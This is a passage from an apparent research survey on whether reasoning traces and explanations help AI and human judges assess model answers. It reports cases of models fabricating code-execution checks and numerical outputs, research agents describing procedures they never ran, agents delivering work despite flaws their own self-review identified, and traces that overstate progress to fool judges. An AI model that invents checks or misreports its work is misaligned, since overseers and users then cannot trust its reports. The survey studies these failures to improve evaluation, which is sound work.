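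The judges' acceptance rates depended more on where the statements appeared than on whether they were true. When the four statements were at the start of the trace, making one of them false lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate only from 61.0% to 58.8%, and GPT-4o's from 18.4% to 13.4%. Further false statements had no consistent effect. For example, GPT-4o accepted 7.8% of the answers in one heavily altered version and 23.4% in another.

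Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy influence the verdicts, but the evidence for fluency is much stronger. Their results also suggest that a strong judge can be strict without reading carefully. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only judge whose balanced accuracy on Natural Questions improved with the trace, yet irrelevant text disrupted its verdicts more than any other judge's.

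Traces can also both help and mislead models that judge agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel on a website. *Gaming the Judge* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the agents' traces lowered the judges' recall, the share of successful runs they accepted, while traces that overstated progress led judges to pass more failed runs.

### Judges that reason before deciding

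Tu and colleagues list as a limitation that their judges could not reason before replying. A small experiment in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this. It separately varied whether the judge saw a written solution along with the answer and whether it could write up to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) of reasoning before its verdict. Three small commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged 40 answers to MATH-500 problems.

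The written solution here is the text the model shows the user before its answer. It excludes any hidden thinking, so for reasoning models it is closer to the explanation for the user than to the trace.

| | Answer only | Answer and written solution |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The way Zhu and colleagues picked the 40 items exaggerates the large gain from written solutions in the top row. They sorted answers by whether they were correct and whether an immediate answer-only verdict on them had been right, then took ten from each of the four groups. The verdicts used for sorting were therefore right on exactly half of the items. The 55.0% average for immediate answer-only verdicts reflects this selection more than the judges' ability, and it would probably be higher on a random sample of problems.

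The other three cells are more informative. Judges that saw only the answer but could reason did as well as judges that read the solution and replied at once. Much of the solution's benefit to a judge seems to come from seeing the problem worked through, which the judge can do itself. For judges that already reasoned, adding the solution raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8%. This is the experiment's fairest estimate of how much the extra text helps, since only the text changes. Half of the answers were correct, so judges could not have improved just by accepting more of them. But the gain amounts to about 7 verdicts out of 120, and a judge allowed more than 200 words of reasoning might have needed the solution even less.

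*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some further support from code. It gave judges pairs of programs, one that passed every test and one that didn't, and asked which was correct. Most of the general-purpose judges wrote their own solution first. Judges did better when they saw the writer's full response, including its comments and reasoning, than when they saw only the code. The forced choice also avoids one of the problems in Tu and colleagues' results, because a judge can't do better just by becoming more trusting.

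However, judges with room to reason don't always check answers independently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the mistakes of judges that read an exchange between a model proposing an answer and a model criticizing it. One task was ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. In between 89% and 100% of the false passes on ARC (wrong answers the judge accepted), the judge adopted the proposer's rule and repeated its worked examples but never tested the rule on the held-back grid. On tasks with test cases, between 35% and 70% of the false passes came from judges that ran only the cases in the transcript, which left the choice of checks to the writer.

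### People reading traces and explanations

Zhu and colleagues gave the same 40 items to 19 university students, who had first passed a test on judging solutions. Working without a calculator or scratch paper, each student judged eight answers without the written solution and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the solution and 80.9% with it. That gap is about 4 judgments out of 152, so the solutions seem to have made no clear difference to these students. They could already judge most of the answers on their own, and the limit of four minutes per problem left them little time to study the solutions.

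People who can't solve the problem might gain more from seeing the trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every right judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and another 25 also saw the full raw traces.

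| | Answer only | With the raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| All judgments that were right | 53.8% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues call the traces "persuasive but not informative", but their figures suggest the traces were somewhat informative. Acceptance rose for correct answers and stayed flat for wrong ones, whereas it should have risen for both if traces only persuaded people. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. However, the improvement rests on about 15 extra acceptances among 100 judgments of correct answers, and people still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

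Their warning has better support in the participants' ratings of the traces. People were, if anything, less accurate when they found a trace helpful. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right only 55.8% of the time. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and were right 66.7% of the time.

The benefit also seems to have depended on what people already knew. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. These subgroups are small, and the comparison is between different people, but the results fit the idea that a trace does little to help judges who can already solve the problem.

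Another group in the study saw arguments for and against the answer instead of a trace. Their overall accuracy was the same as with the trace, 60.4%, but they accepted fewer wrong answers (46.9%) and fewer correct ones (67.7%). Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers would do better with the two-sided arguments than with the raw trace.

Length alone can raise people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a model's answer was to be correct. The model's explanations ranged from a single sentence stating the answer and the model's confidence in it to a long version, typically around 100 words. People were more confident after short explanations than after the single sentence, and most confident after the long ones.

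Long explanations didn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones any better than a single sentence did. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, and the statistical test favoured no difference between them. The models' internal probabilities gave much higher AUCs, between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models had information that their explanations didn't convey.

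The explanations came from older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and were not raw traces. A modern trace can be many times longer, so it may inflate confidence more, or readers may stop paying attention to it. The experiment doesn't show which.

### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

All the results so far describe what happens to the judge. Zhu and colleagues also propose a score for the explanation itself, which they call balanced verifiability. It starts by sorting answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the judge would have accepted it without the explanation. Then it asks how often the judge is right in each group after reading the explanation, and averages the four shares:

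balanced verifiability = ¼ × (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

The subscripts refer to the answer-only verdict. TP is a correct answer the judge accepted, FN a correct answer it rejected, TN a wrong answer it rejected, and FP a wrong answer it accepted. An invented example with 100 answers shows how this works.

| Group | Answers | Right verdicts after reading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP: correct, accepted at first | 40 | 38 | 0.95 |
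| FN: correct, rejected at first | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| TN: wrong, rejected at first | 30 | 24 | 0.80 |
| FP: wrong, accepted at first | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |

The average is 0.69. As with balanced accuracy, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.5.

The score is useful for comparing explanations with each other, but it doesn't measure whether reading them was better than not reading them. In the example, the judge's balanced accuracy rises from 70% to 75% after reading, so the explanations helped, but you can't tell this from the score of 0.69. A judge that ignores every explanation and repeats its first verdict scores exactly 0.5, however accurate those first verdicts were.

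In Zhu and colleagues' main experiments, the judge reasoned before giving its answer-only verdict but replied immediately after reading the explanation. They chose this combination because it agreed best with the students. A change of verdict may therefore come from the explanation or from the lack of reasoning before the second verdict.

Zhu and colleagues asked whether training makes models' explanations easier to judge. They followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through four stages: the raw model, the model after training on example answers, the model after training on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers, and the released version. On GSM8K, Tulu's accuracy rose at each stage, from 32% to 66%, 82% and 88%. Its balanced verifiability rose from 0.74 to 0.85, fell to 0.82, then rose to 0.84.

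They conclude that training improves accuracy without consistently improving verifiability, but their detailed results suggest something a little different. The released version scored between 0.05 and 0.13 higher than the raw model in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Most of that gain came in the second stage, when the models learned from example answers. Results after that stage were mixed.

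Before preference training, judges who read Tulu's explanations on GSM8K caught 72% of the wrong answers they had first accepted. After it, they caught only 60%, which is worrying. Zhu and colleagues think that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes cues that a judge could use. This is plausible, but the remaining wrong answers may also be harder to judge. As a model improves, it stops making easy mistakes, so more of its wrong answers come from hard problems, where judges would probably struggle however the model writes. Testing judges on the same wrong answers explained in two styles would separate these effects.

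The same problem affects their comparison of seven models, in which the more accurate ones tended to have less verifiable explanations. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, OLMo 2 got 56% of the answers right and had a verifiability of 0.65, while DeepSeek-V3 got 83% right and had a verifiability of 0.56. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong and the judge had at first rejected its answer, the judge stuck with the rejection only 28% of the time after reading the explanation. Llama 4 Maverick was one exception to the trend. On MATH-500, it got 90% of the problems right and had the most verifiable explanations of all seven models, at 0.83. The scores for the most accurate models are also based on very few mistakes, since a model that is right 98% of the time makes about four in 200 questions.

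### Rewriting the explanation

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of having a second model rewrite explanations to make errors easier to see, while leaving the final answer unchanged. Changing only the style didn't work reliably. Numbered steps, more formal wording and shorter text all lowered verifiability on GSM8K for each of the three models they tried. Adding expressions of doubt to the explanations for the answers the model was least sure of also did little, with gains typically below 0.02, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

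Two methods did help. The first, reflect-and-rephrase, has a model compare the solution with several other solutions to the same problem, note where they disagree, and rewrite the explanation so that the doubtful steps stand out. On the two mathematics datasets, this raised balanced verifiability in every case, by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, perhaps because several attempts to recall a date can all produce the same wrong answer.

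For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used a method called oracle-rephrase. A model lists the claims in the explanation, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the rewritten explanation includes a note beside every claim that failed. This raised verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09 on both factual datasets they tested. On MMLU, judges caught 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers that they had first accepted, up from 29%.

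Both methods give the judge information that was not in the original explanation, which is probably why they work when changes of style do not. This added information also makes it hard to attribute the gain to the explanation. A judge given only the other solutions, or only the stronger model's list of false claims, might have done just as well, and Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

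## Does the language of self-checking track correctness?

Raw traces contain many remarks such as "Wait, let me check" and "Yes, that's right". These remarks modestly predict whether the step beside them is correct, but the amount of checking in a trace is a much weaker predictor of whether the final answer is correct. In this section, "quality" means the correctness of a single step or the final answer, except in the discussion of debate arguments and research reports.

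### Most checks leave the result unchanged

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, collected traces from four open-weight reasoning models on four sets of math problems. They split each trace at line breaks and had GPT-5 label each piece. A piece counted as reflective only if the model commented on its own reasoning, so a plain calculation didn't qualify. Reflective pieces often made up about a third of a trace, and sometimes more.

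GPT-5 then sorted the reflective pieces into rethinks, where the model changes its approach, and rechecks, where it verifies a result it already has. In the traces of one model, Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of the reflective pieces, depending on the problem set. The result stayed the same in 85% to 95% of rechecks.

All four models had the highest share of reflective pieces on MATH500, whose problems are easier than those from AIME, a selective American math competition. Rechecks also made up a larger share of the reflection on the easier problem sets. Frequent checking in a trace is therefore not a reliable sign that the model found the problem difficult.

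In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model keeps reasoning after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of math problems. A language model marked each point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they checked. A rule-based program then compared each candidate with the answer key.

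Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections ended with the answer they had started from. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Averaged over the five problem sets, final answers were between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates, depending on the model. The text after the first candidate produced this small gain using between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens.

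In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used finer categories and came to a similar view. They sorted 277,534 steps into 17 types. People labelled 9,841 of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest. When models double-checked an answer, they mostly just looked back over their work and seldom diagnosed the cause of an error or changed strategy. Looking back also did little to separate correct traces from incorrect ones. The average difference between the two groups was −0.018 in the language model's labels, and the interval from the human labels ran from −0.073 to +0.092, so the difference could be in either direction.

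Models that make these shallow checks may be capable of more thorough ones. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself and prompted it to reflect more thoroughly, and it fixed 43. However, the model might have got some of the 62 right on a second attempt without that prompt.

### What a passed check is worth

If a check could have exposed an error and finds none, that is evidence that the answer is correct, even though the check changes nothing. In the train-journey trace, counting the minutes would have exposed a slip in the subtraction, so the fact that both methods gave 215 is a reason for confidence.

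A passed check is a better reason to trust a result when the check would have caught more errors. In this invented example, the two checks confirm results equally often, and correct results always pass both.

| | Good check | Weak check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results (of 1,000) | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong results | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong results caught | 80 | 80 |
| Results that pass | 920 | 920 |
| Chance of being correct before the check | 90% | 60% |
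| Chance of being correct after passing | 98% | 65% |

Both checks are confirmatory 92% of the time, within the range Long and colleagues found, but the good check removes four-fifths of the errors and the weak check removes one-fifth. The share of confirmatory checks can't be used to tell them apart, because a check counts as confirmatory whenever it finds no error, even if there was one.

Long and colleagues then built a system that interrupts a recheck if similar ones have rarely found errors. It reduced token use by up to 20.3% while keeping accuracy about the same. This is good evidence that a model can solve problems without many of its checks, but weaker evidence that a reader learns nothing from them. A passed check doesn't change the result, so its main use is to change how much someone trusts that result.

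Many of the checks in real traces are probably closer to the weak kind, because a model that rechecks its work tends to repeat its original reasoning. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied passages that only affirm what came before, in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. In one example, a model has to count the ways to shelve three math books and five English books if the books on each subject must stay together. At one point it writes 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and then "Yes, that's correct."

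The model multiplied correctly, but its count of the arrangements is wrong. The two blocks of books can go in only two orders, so there are 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440 arrangements. The model's figure would be right if only the math books had to stay together. Repeating the multiplication would not reveal this error.

Liu and colleagues also restarted traces from the points where such passages began, to see what else the model might have written. At one of these points in the bookshelf trace, the model began another check in one of four attempts and went straight to the result in the other three. More generally, the opening words of affirming passages had lower probabilities than those of other reflections, which suggests that the model was often undecided between checking and moving on. If so, whether a trace contains a given check is partly luck. The comparison is approximate, because the model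 that identified affirming passages was only 80.6% accurate. Blocking the word "wait" wherever a model gave it a low probability shortened the output of five models by between 8.4% and 18.7%, with little effect on accuracy.

A check on the final answer can be weak evidence too. In another invented example, consistent with the results of Kang and colleagues, a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right at first, and then checks each answer once.

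| First answer | After the check | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same answer | 698 |
| Correct | Wrong answer | 2 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 250 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 32 |
| Wrong | Correct answer | 18 |

Checking raises the model's accuracy from 70.0% to 71.6%, and about 95% of checks confirm the first answer. Confirmed answers are correct 73.6% of the time (698 of 948), barely more often than final answers overall, so a judge learns little from a confirmation. A change of answer is more informative. Only 35% of changed answers (18 of 52) are correct, so the judge should trust them less, even though the changes fixed more answers than they broke. Changed answers are less accurate because nearly all of them come from questions the model got wrong the first time.

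### Remarks about individual steps

A remark about one step is a different kind of evidence from a confirmation of the whole answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed data on remarks about single steps. It turns each trace into a graph whose nodes are sentences or parts of sentences. Each node gets one of eight labels for its role, such as plan, fact, reasoning, assumption, reflection or conclusion. Links run from earlier nodes to later ones and have 14 possible labels.

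Suppose the train-journey trace had read: "240 − 25 = 225. That looks off. 240 − 25 = 215." A "negative" link would join the first calculation to "That looks off", and an "attack" link would join it to the corrected calculation. Other remarks get "positive" or "uncertain" links. A "verify" link goes from a result to a plan to check it, and a "support" link joins two matching results that the model reached independently.

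Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people on each trace. Their agreement was 0.89 for the points and 0.92 for the links, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini models then annotated 1,260 traces, containing about 247,700 steps. The traces came from five models, each of which answered 30 AIME problems, 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond, and 24 debate questions. The five were three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B) and two non-reasoning models (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3).

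For the math and science questions, Gemini 3 Flash graded each reasoning step as correct, wrong in itself, or properly derived from an earlier error. Its input included the question and the closely linked earlier steps, but not the whole trace because that would have been too long. The table covers the three reasoning models.

| The model's remark about the step | Steps graded correct |
|---|---|
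| Positive | 78.1% |
| Uncertain | 66.2% |
| Negative | 45.6% |

The odds that a step was correct were about four times as high when the model's remark about it was positive as when it was negative. Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that these remarks aren't just filler. But a judge who graded steps by the remarks' tone alone would make many mistakes, because more than a fifth of the steps with positive remarks were wrong and nearly half of those with negative remarks were correct.

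These grades come from an AI judge, which also makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues reviewed 153 of the steps it flagged as errors and found that 61.4% were clearly errors, 19.0% were errors to some extent, and 19.6% were not errors. Because they reviewed only flagged steps, the results don't show how many errors the judge missed.

If the judge's mistakes were random, they would make the differences in the table look smaller than they are. But the models and the judge may both detect blatant errors and miss subtle ones, which would make remarks appear to track correctness better than they do. The judge was given only the text before each step, so it couldn't copy the tone of the remark that came after.

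The debate questions offer some support that depends less on an AI's opinion. Lee and colleagues measured quality there as the strength of an argument, using scores from an existing collection of 30,000 human-rated arguments. Arguments that the models commented on positively again tended to score higher than those they doubted. The method relied on Gemini to match each argument in a trace to similar ones in the collection, and a review of 401 matches found 84.3% of them good and another 13.0% partly good. The ratings are also noisy. Two nearly identical religious arguments against capital punishment had scores of 0.42 and 1.0.

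Explicit corrections are a more promising signal than remarks. When a model replaced one statement with another that contradicted it, 84% of the replacement steps were correct, compared with 64% of the originals. About 20% of the replacements fed into a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. A judge therefore has good reason to give the replacement more weight than the original.

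Still, the AI judge rated 64% of the original statements correct, so a phrase such as "Wait, no" often introduces a change to something that was right. The two percentages show that more statements were corrected than made wrong, but not how many were made wrong.

Some negative language doesn't indicate a mistake. In a proof by contradiction, the model deliberately assumes something false in order to refute it. Lee and colleagues found 161 passages of this kind. A judge who counted every rejected statement as an error would mark down a valid proof.

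Automatic graders can also wrongly flag this language as errors. Lee and colleagues decided against using process reward models, which score solutions step by step, partly because the leading ones had no training on long traces. Between 24% and 51% of the passages such models flagged as errors were plans or reflections. A sentence like "Let me double-check" makes no claim about the problem, so it can't be a mathematical error.

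### Errors that never reach the answer

Even if a judge could spot every wrong step, it would still have to work out whether the answer depended on it. Lee and colleagues used their links to follow each error in the reasoning models' traces:

- 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of work.
- 6.0% fed into a final answer that was nevertheless correct.
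- 14.4% fed into a wrong final answer.

A model might start on the train problem by converting both times to seconds, make a mistake, abandon that attempt and start again in minutes. A judge who rejects any trace containing an error would reject this one, even though the mistake has no effect on the final answer of 215.

The 79.6% may be too high because it relies on Gemini to find the links, and a missed link can make an error look unused when the answer depended on it. Compared with the hand-made annotations, Gemini's links had an F1 score of 0.646, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of Gemini's links that were right with the share of human links it found. The score was 0.869 on 30 of the automatic annotations, but there a person edited Gemini's work instead of starting from scratch, which makes agreement easier.

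The percentages are also calculated over errors rather than traces, so the 14.4% is not the chance that a trace with an error ends in a wrong answer. One long trace with ten failed attempts can contribute dozens of harmless errors, while a short trace may contain only the one that made its answer wrong.

Remarks about individual steps are poor evidence about the final answer, partly because of how errors propagate. A model can flag a faulty step and then drop it, so the error never reaches the answer. It can also confirm ten correct steps and make its one serious mistake in a step that has no remark.

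### Why the amount of checking is a poor guide

The rise from 64% to 84% in *ReasoningFlow* covers only cases in which the model explicitly corrected itself, so it is compatible with the finding that checks rarely change anything. If the figures from Long and colleagues apply here too, those cases are a small minority of all checks, and most of the "let me check" passages that a judge reads will have no correction after them.

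The timing of the checks also matters. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 checks on intermediate steps per trace and 6.1 on a complete answer. A model that fixes a mistake in an intermediate step gets a better first answer. Kang and colleagues measured only the improvement after the first answer, so their small gains don't mean that earlier checks are useless.

Their training experiment also suggests that most of the benefit lies in the first answer. They took traces with many repeated checks and cut them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two small models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest version did 4.05 percentage points better than models trained on the shortest, although the longest version contained only about half as many questions. Better first answers accounted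 for 3.75 of those points, and later checks for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suspect that longer traces help by showing several routes to one solution.

Counting checks can mislead a judge in another way, because models reflect more on easier problems. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy problems right, averaging ten checks on each, and half of hard problems right, averaging five. In a mixture of the two, answers with more checks will be correct more often. A judge that learned this pattern could appear to evaluate the reasoning when it was only detecting how easy the question was. It might be unable to tell which of several answers to the same question is better.

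A judge may be able to apply what it learns about one model's remarks to other models. Lee and colleagues compared how often different combinations of points and links appeared, using a measure on which 0 means identical patterns. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 0.010, while two ordinary models from the same families, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 0.083. But traces with the same structure needn't be equally reliable. Two models could write "that looks right" equally often and in the same places, yet one could be wrong far more often.

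### Checks that never took place

Besides running weak checks, a model can report a check it never carried out, and a judge who reads only the text may be unable to tell. Rewarding text that sounds carefully checked could make such false reports more common.

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) could catch some of these cases because they ran the models' programs themselves. Their benchmark has 436 textbook problems in atmospheric and environmental science. In one condition, the model writes a program and the researchers grade its output. In the other, the model works in prose and states its answer.

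A search of the models' replies flagged 26 for claiming that a computer had run something and returned a result. Two automated annotators and then two experts reviewed these replies, leaving ten confirmed fabrications. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a family of models adapted to climate topics, two from Qwen3.6-27B, and none from the leading models.

The ten cases are a lower bound, because the search looked only for certain wording and covered replies but not reasoning traces. The study shows that models sometimes invent checks, but not how often. It found no cases among the leading models, which is only mildly reassuring.

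In one of the ten, ClimateGPT-70B printed what looked like two computer sessions, headed "Test it" and "Check it", which both appeared to give 0.05. When the researchers ran the model's program, it returned 0.2333, and the correct answer was 1.29. The formula under "Check it" comes to about 4.67, so a judge with a calculator could have shown that this check was false without running any code.

The same model attached another invented check to a correct solution. After its program, it wrote out a session with a nonexistent grading tool, in which the result was 1,500,000. The program actually returned 0.000005, the right answer, and the solution passed because Ran and colleagues graded the program's output. A judge who believed the invented session would have rejected the solution.

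A model can also invent a check and still match the answer key. Ran and colleagues re-examined an older benchmark and found a model that described running code to calculate how fast water soaks into soil. Its code would have given about 4.63 for one value, but the model reported 3.87. That matched the correct multiple-choice option, so the answer was scored as correct.

Qwen3.6-27B produced an even more convincing case. It listed nine numerical outputs, some to more than a dozen digits, with a statement that its code had produced them. They differed from the program's real output at the seventh digit. The numbers were so close that no judge could notice the difference by reading, but the mismatch shows that they didn't come from running the code.

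The leading models had a milder version of the problem. One question about air pollution explicitly required Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5's response labelled its coefficients as Turner's but used a different set. The rest of the working was correct, so a judge who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

In open-ended research, a report can describe whole procedures that nobody carried out. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to each of eight AI systems. For each task, the system had to plan a study, carry it out, write it up and review its own work. Quality here means sound research with an accurate report.

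In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. Its report described a robustness check that supposedly catalogued 30 comments about environment in one text and 14 claims about heredity in the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the model had scored itself. An AI grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave it full marks on every dimension.

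Fei and colleagues found invented results in 3 of 100 runs for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. But claims that the system's own files didn't support were common in all systems. For example, the code differed from the stated method in 72.1% of all runs. An AI judge made these counts, and it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs.

Real self-reviews could be misleading too. MiniMax-M3 described its calculation of statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect) as the best part of its paper. But the calculation counted a factor of six twice and gave 23%, while the usual method gives between 8% and 14%.

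In the most common failure, which occurred in 660 of the 800 runs, the system found a serious flaw in its own work and then delivered the work without fixing it. In one study of energy use in buildings, the system reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its self-review, it noted that the neural network was almost certainly broken and called the main finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. A judge who took the self-review as a sign of careful work would have given the system credit for a warning it had ignored.

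Fei and colleagues also tested an AI judge with different evidence. A judge that read only the transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had identified, and 70.2% of the failures it reported were real. A judge that could open the code, logs and data found 80.7%, and 85.4% of its reports were real. This second judge also worked in several stages and could run code, so access to the files may not explain the whole improvement.

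## Does the trace show how the answer was reached?

The trace does not reliably show how the answer was reached. A trace can end on one answer while the model gives another, and judges are poor at telling which steps changed the outcome. How much this matters depends on the judge's purpose. Quality here means a correct final answer, except where the judge is trying to predict what the model will do next.

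A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and valid if its written steps support the conclusion. Suppose a model has to factor 8,051 and writes 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. This argument is valid whether the model found the factors this way or had memorized them and then wrote algebra to fit, and a judge scoring the answer can accept it in either case.

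Now suppose the judge wants to know whether the same model can factor 8,633. If the trace is faithful, the model probably can, because the same method gives 8,633 = 93² − 4² = 89 × 97. If the model only remembered the first pair of factors, the trace is little evidence that it can find these. A judge needs the trace to be faithful when using it to infer how reliable a model is, what it is trying to do, or how it will behave on new questions.

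A trace can also be faithful but invalid. If a model calculated 240 − 25 = 225 on the way to its answer, a trace containing that line accurately records a mistake, which is very useful to a judge.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

The easiest failure to detect is a final answer that differs from the trace's conclusion. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, produced many such cases by arguing with models. After each model answered a question, they pushed back for eight rounds without offering new evidence, using tactics such as expressing doubt, appealing to experts and suggesting a specific wrong answer.

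After each round, Li and colleagues recorded whether the final answer was correct and which answer the trace had reached. To identify the latter, they gave up to 6,000 characters of the trace to a judge model, Qwen3-32B, without the question or answer key. The judge output an option letter, or "N" if the trace reached no clear conclusion.

One question asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. The correct option was C, between two folds in the throat. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its trace and ended on C, but gave D, "at all three sites", as its final answer.

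Li and colleagues measured how often this happens by looking at the first time each initially correct answer turned wrong. The table shows their results for Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a separate thinking phase.

| Questions | Thinking | First flips to a wrong answer | Flips where the trace still reached the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | On | 67 | 50.7% |
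| General knowledge, four options | Off | 179 | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, up to ten options) | On | 40 | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, up to ten options) | Off | 82 | 14.6% |

The counts suggest a milder effect than their conclusion that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. On the general-knowledge questions, turning thinking on raised the number of these mismatches from about 23 to 34, while flips where the trace did not hold the correct answer fell from about 156 to 33. Much of the rise in the mismatches' share of flips, from 12.8% to 50.7%, therefore comes from thinking preventing the other kind of flip. A user would still be better off with thinking on, since the model gave way 12.0% of the time instead of 30.1%.

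On school math problems, the trace held the correct answer in only 8 of 25 flips (32%). Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the answer is the last number in the calculation, which leaves little room for the trace and the answer to differ.

The mismatches don't seem to come from errors by the judge. When GPT-4o read 100 of the mismatched traces, it picked the same letter as the judge for 86, a different letter for 1, and no letter for 13. It always picked a letter for traces where both the conclusion and the answer were right, so some of the mismatched traces were probably ambiguous.

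A judge who scored only the tonsil trace would approve it, and the user would still receive the wrong answer. Anyone who scores traces alone should at least compare the trace's conclusion with the final answer, which takes little effort.

When the trace and the final answer differ, the judge can't assume the trace is right. Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace's conclusion. On the general-knowledge questions, this made a right answer wrong in 56% of the cases where it was used and a wrong answer right in 13%. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 35% and 19%. Their explanation is that a trace written under pressure also contains the user's wrong suggestion, which can end up in the rewritten answer.

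Those results also mean that, in more than half of the general-knowledge cases, the answer would have been right if left alone. The finding that about half of traces contain the correct answer applies only to answers that have just turned wrong, and a judge without an answer key isn't told which answers those are.

Mismatches are much rarer when nobody is arguing with the model. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) studied about 65,000 traces in six languages, mostly on history and politics. The team translated the non-English traces into English, removed the final answers, and had Llama 4 Scout choose the option that the remaining text supported. Across six models, its choice differed from the model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of English cases and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean ones. Translation errors may explain part of the gap between the two languages. The measure is also rough,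 since Llama 4 Scout agreed with human annotators on only 62.5% of 24 test items.

A mismatch may still be a useful warning. The figures from Ovalle and colleagues imply that 42% to 56% of the mismatched English answers were wrong, compared with 11% to 13% of all English answers. But this gap could also arise if Llama 4 Scout saw the question along with the trace, as the human annotators did. It may then sometimes have answered from its own knowledge instead of the trace, which would produce disagreements mainly where the evaluated model was wrong. The judge that Li and colleagues used could not do this as easily, because it never saw the question.

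### Which steps changed the outcome

Even when a trace agrees with its answer, a reader may be wrong about which steps mattered. *ReasoningFlow* inferred from the text which steps fed into the answer, whereas Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect by rerunning the model. They cut a trace off at each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it ended with the same answer as the original trace. They call the change in this share the step's advantage:

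advantage = share reaching the original answer just after the step − share reaching it just before the step

Suppose the train-journey model reaches 215 in 45 of 50 reruns started just before its self-check and in 46 of 50 started just after it. The self-check's advantage is 0.02, so it made almost no difference to the outcome.

Steps that read alike can have very different effects on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. In one geometry trace, the model wondered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and this did not change the chance. Later it wondered whether the error was in the coordinates of one point. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

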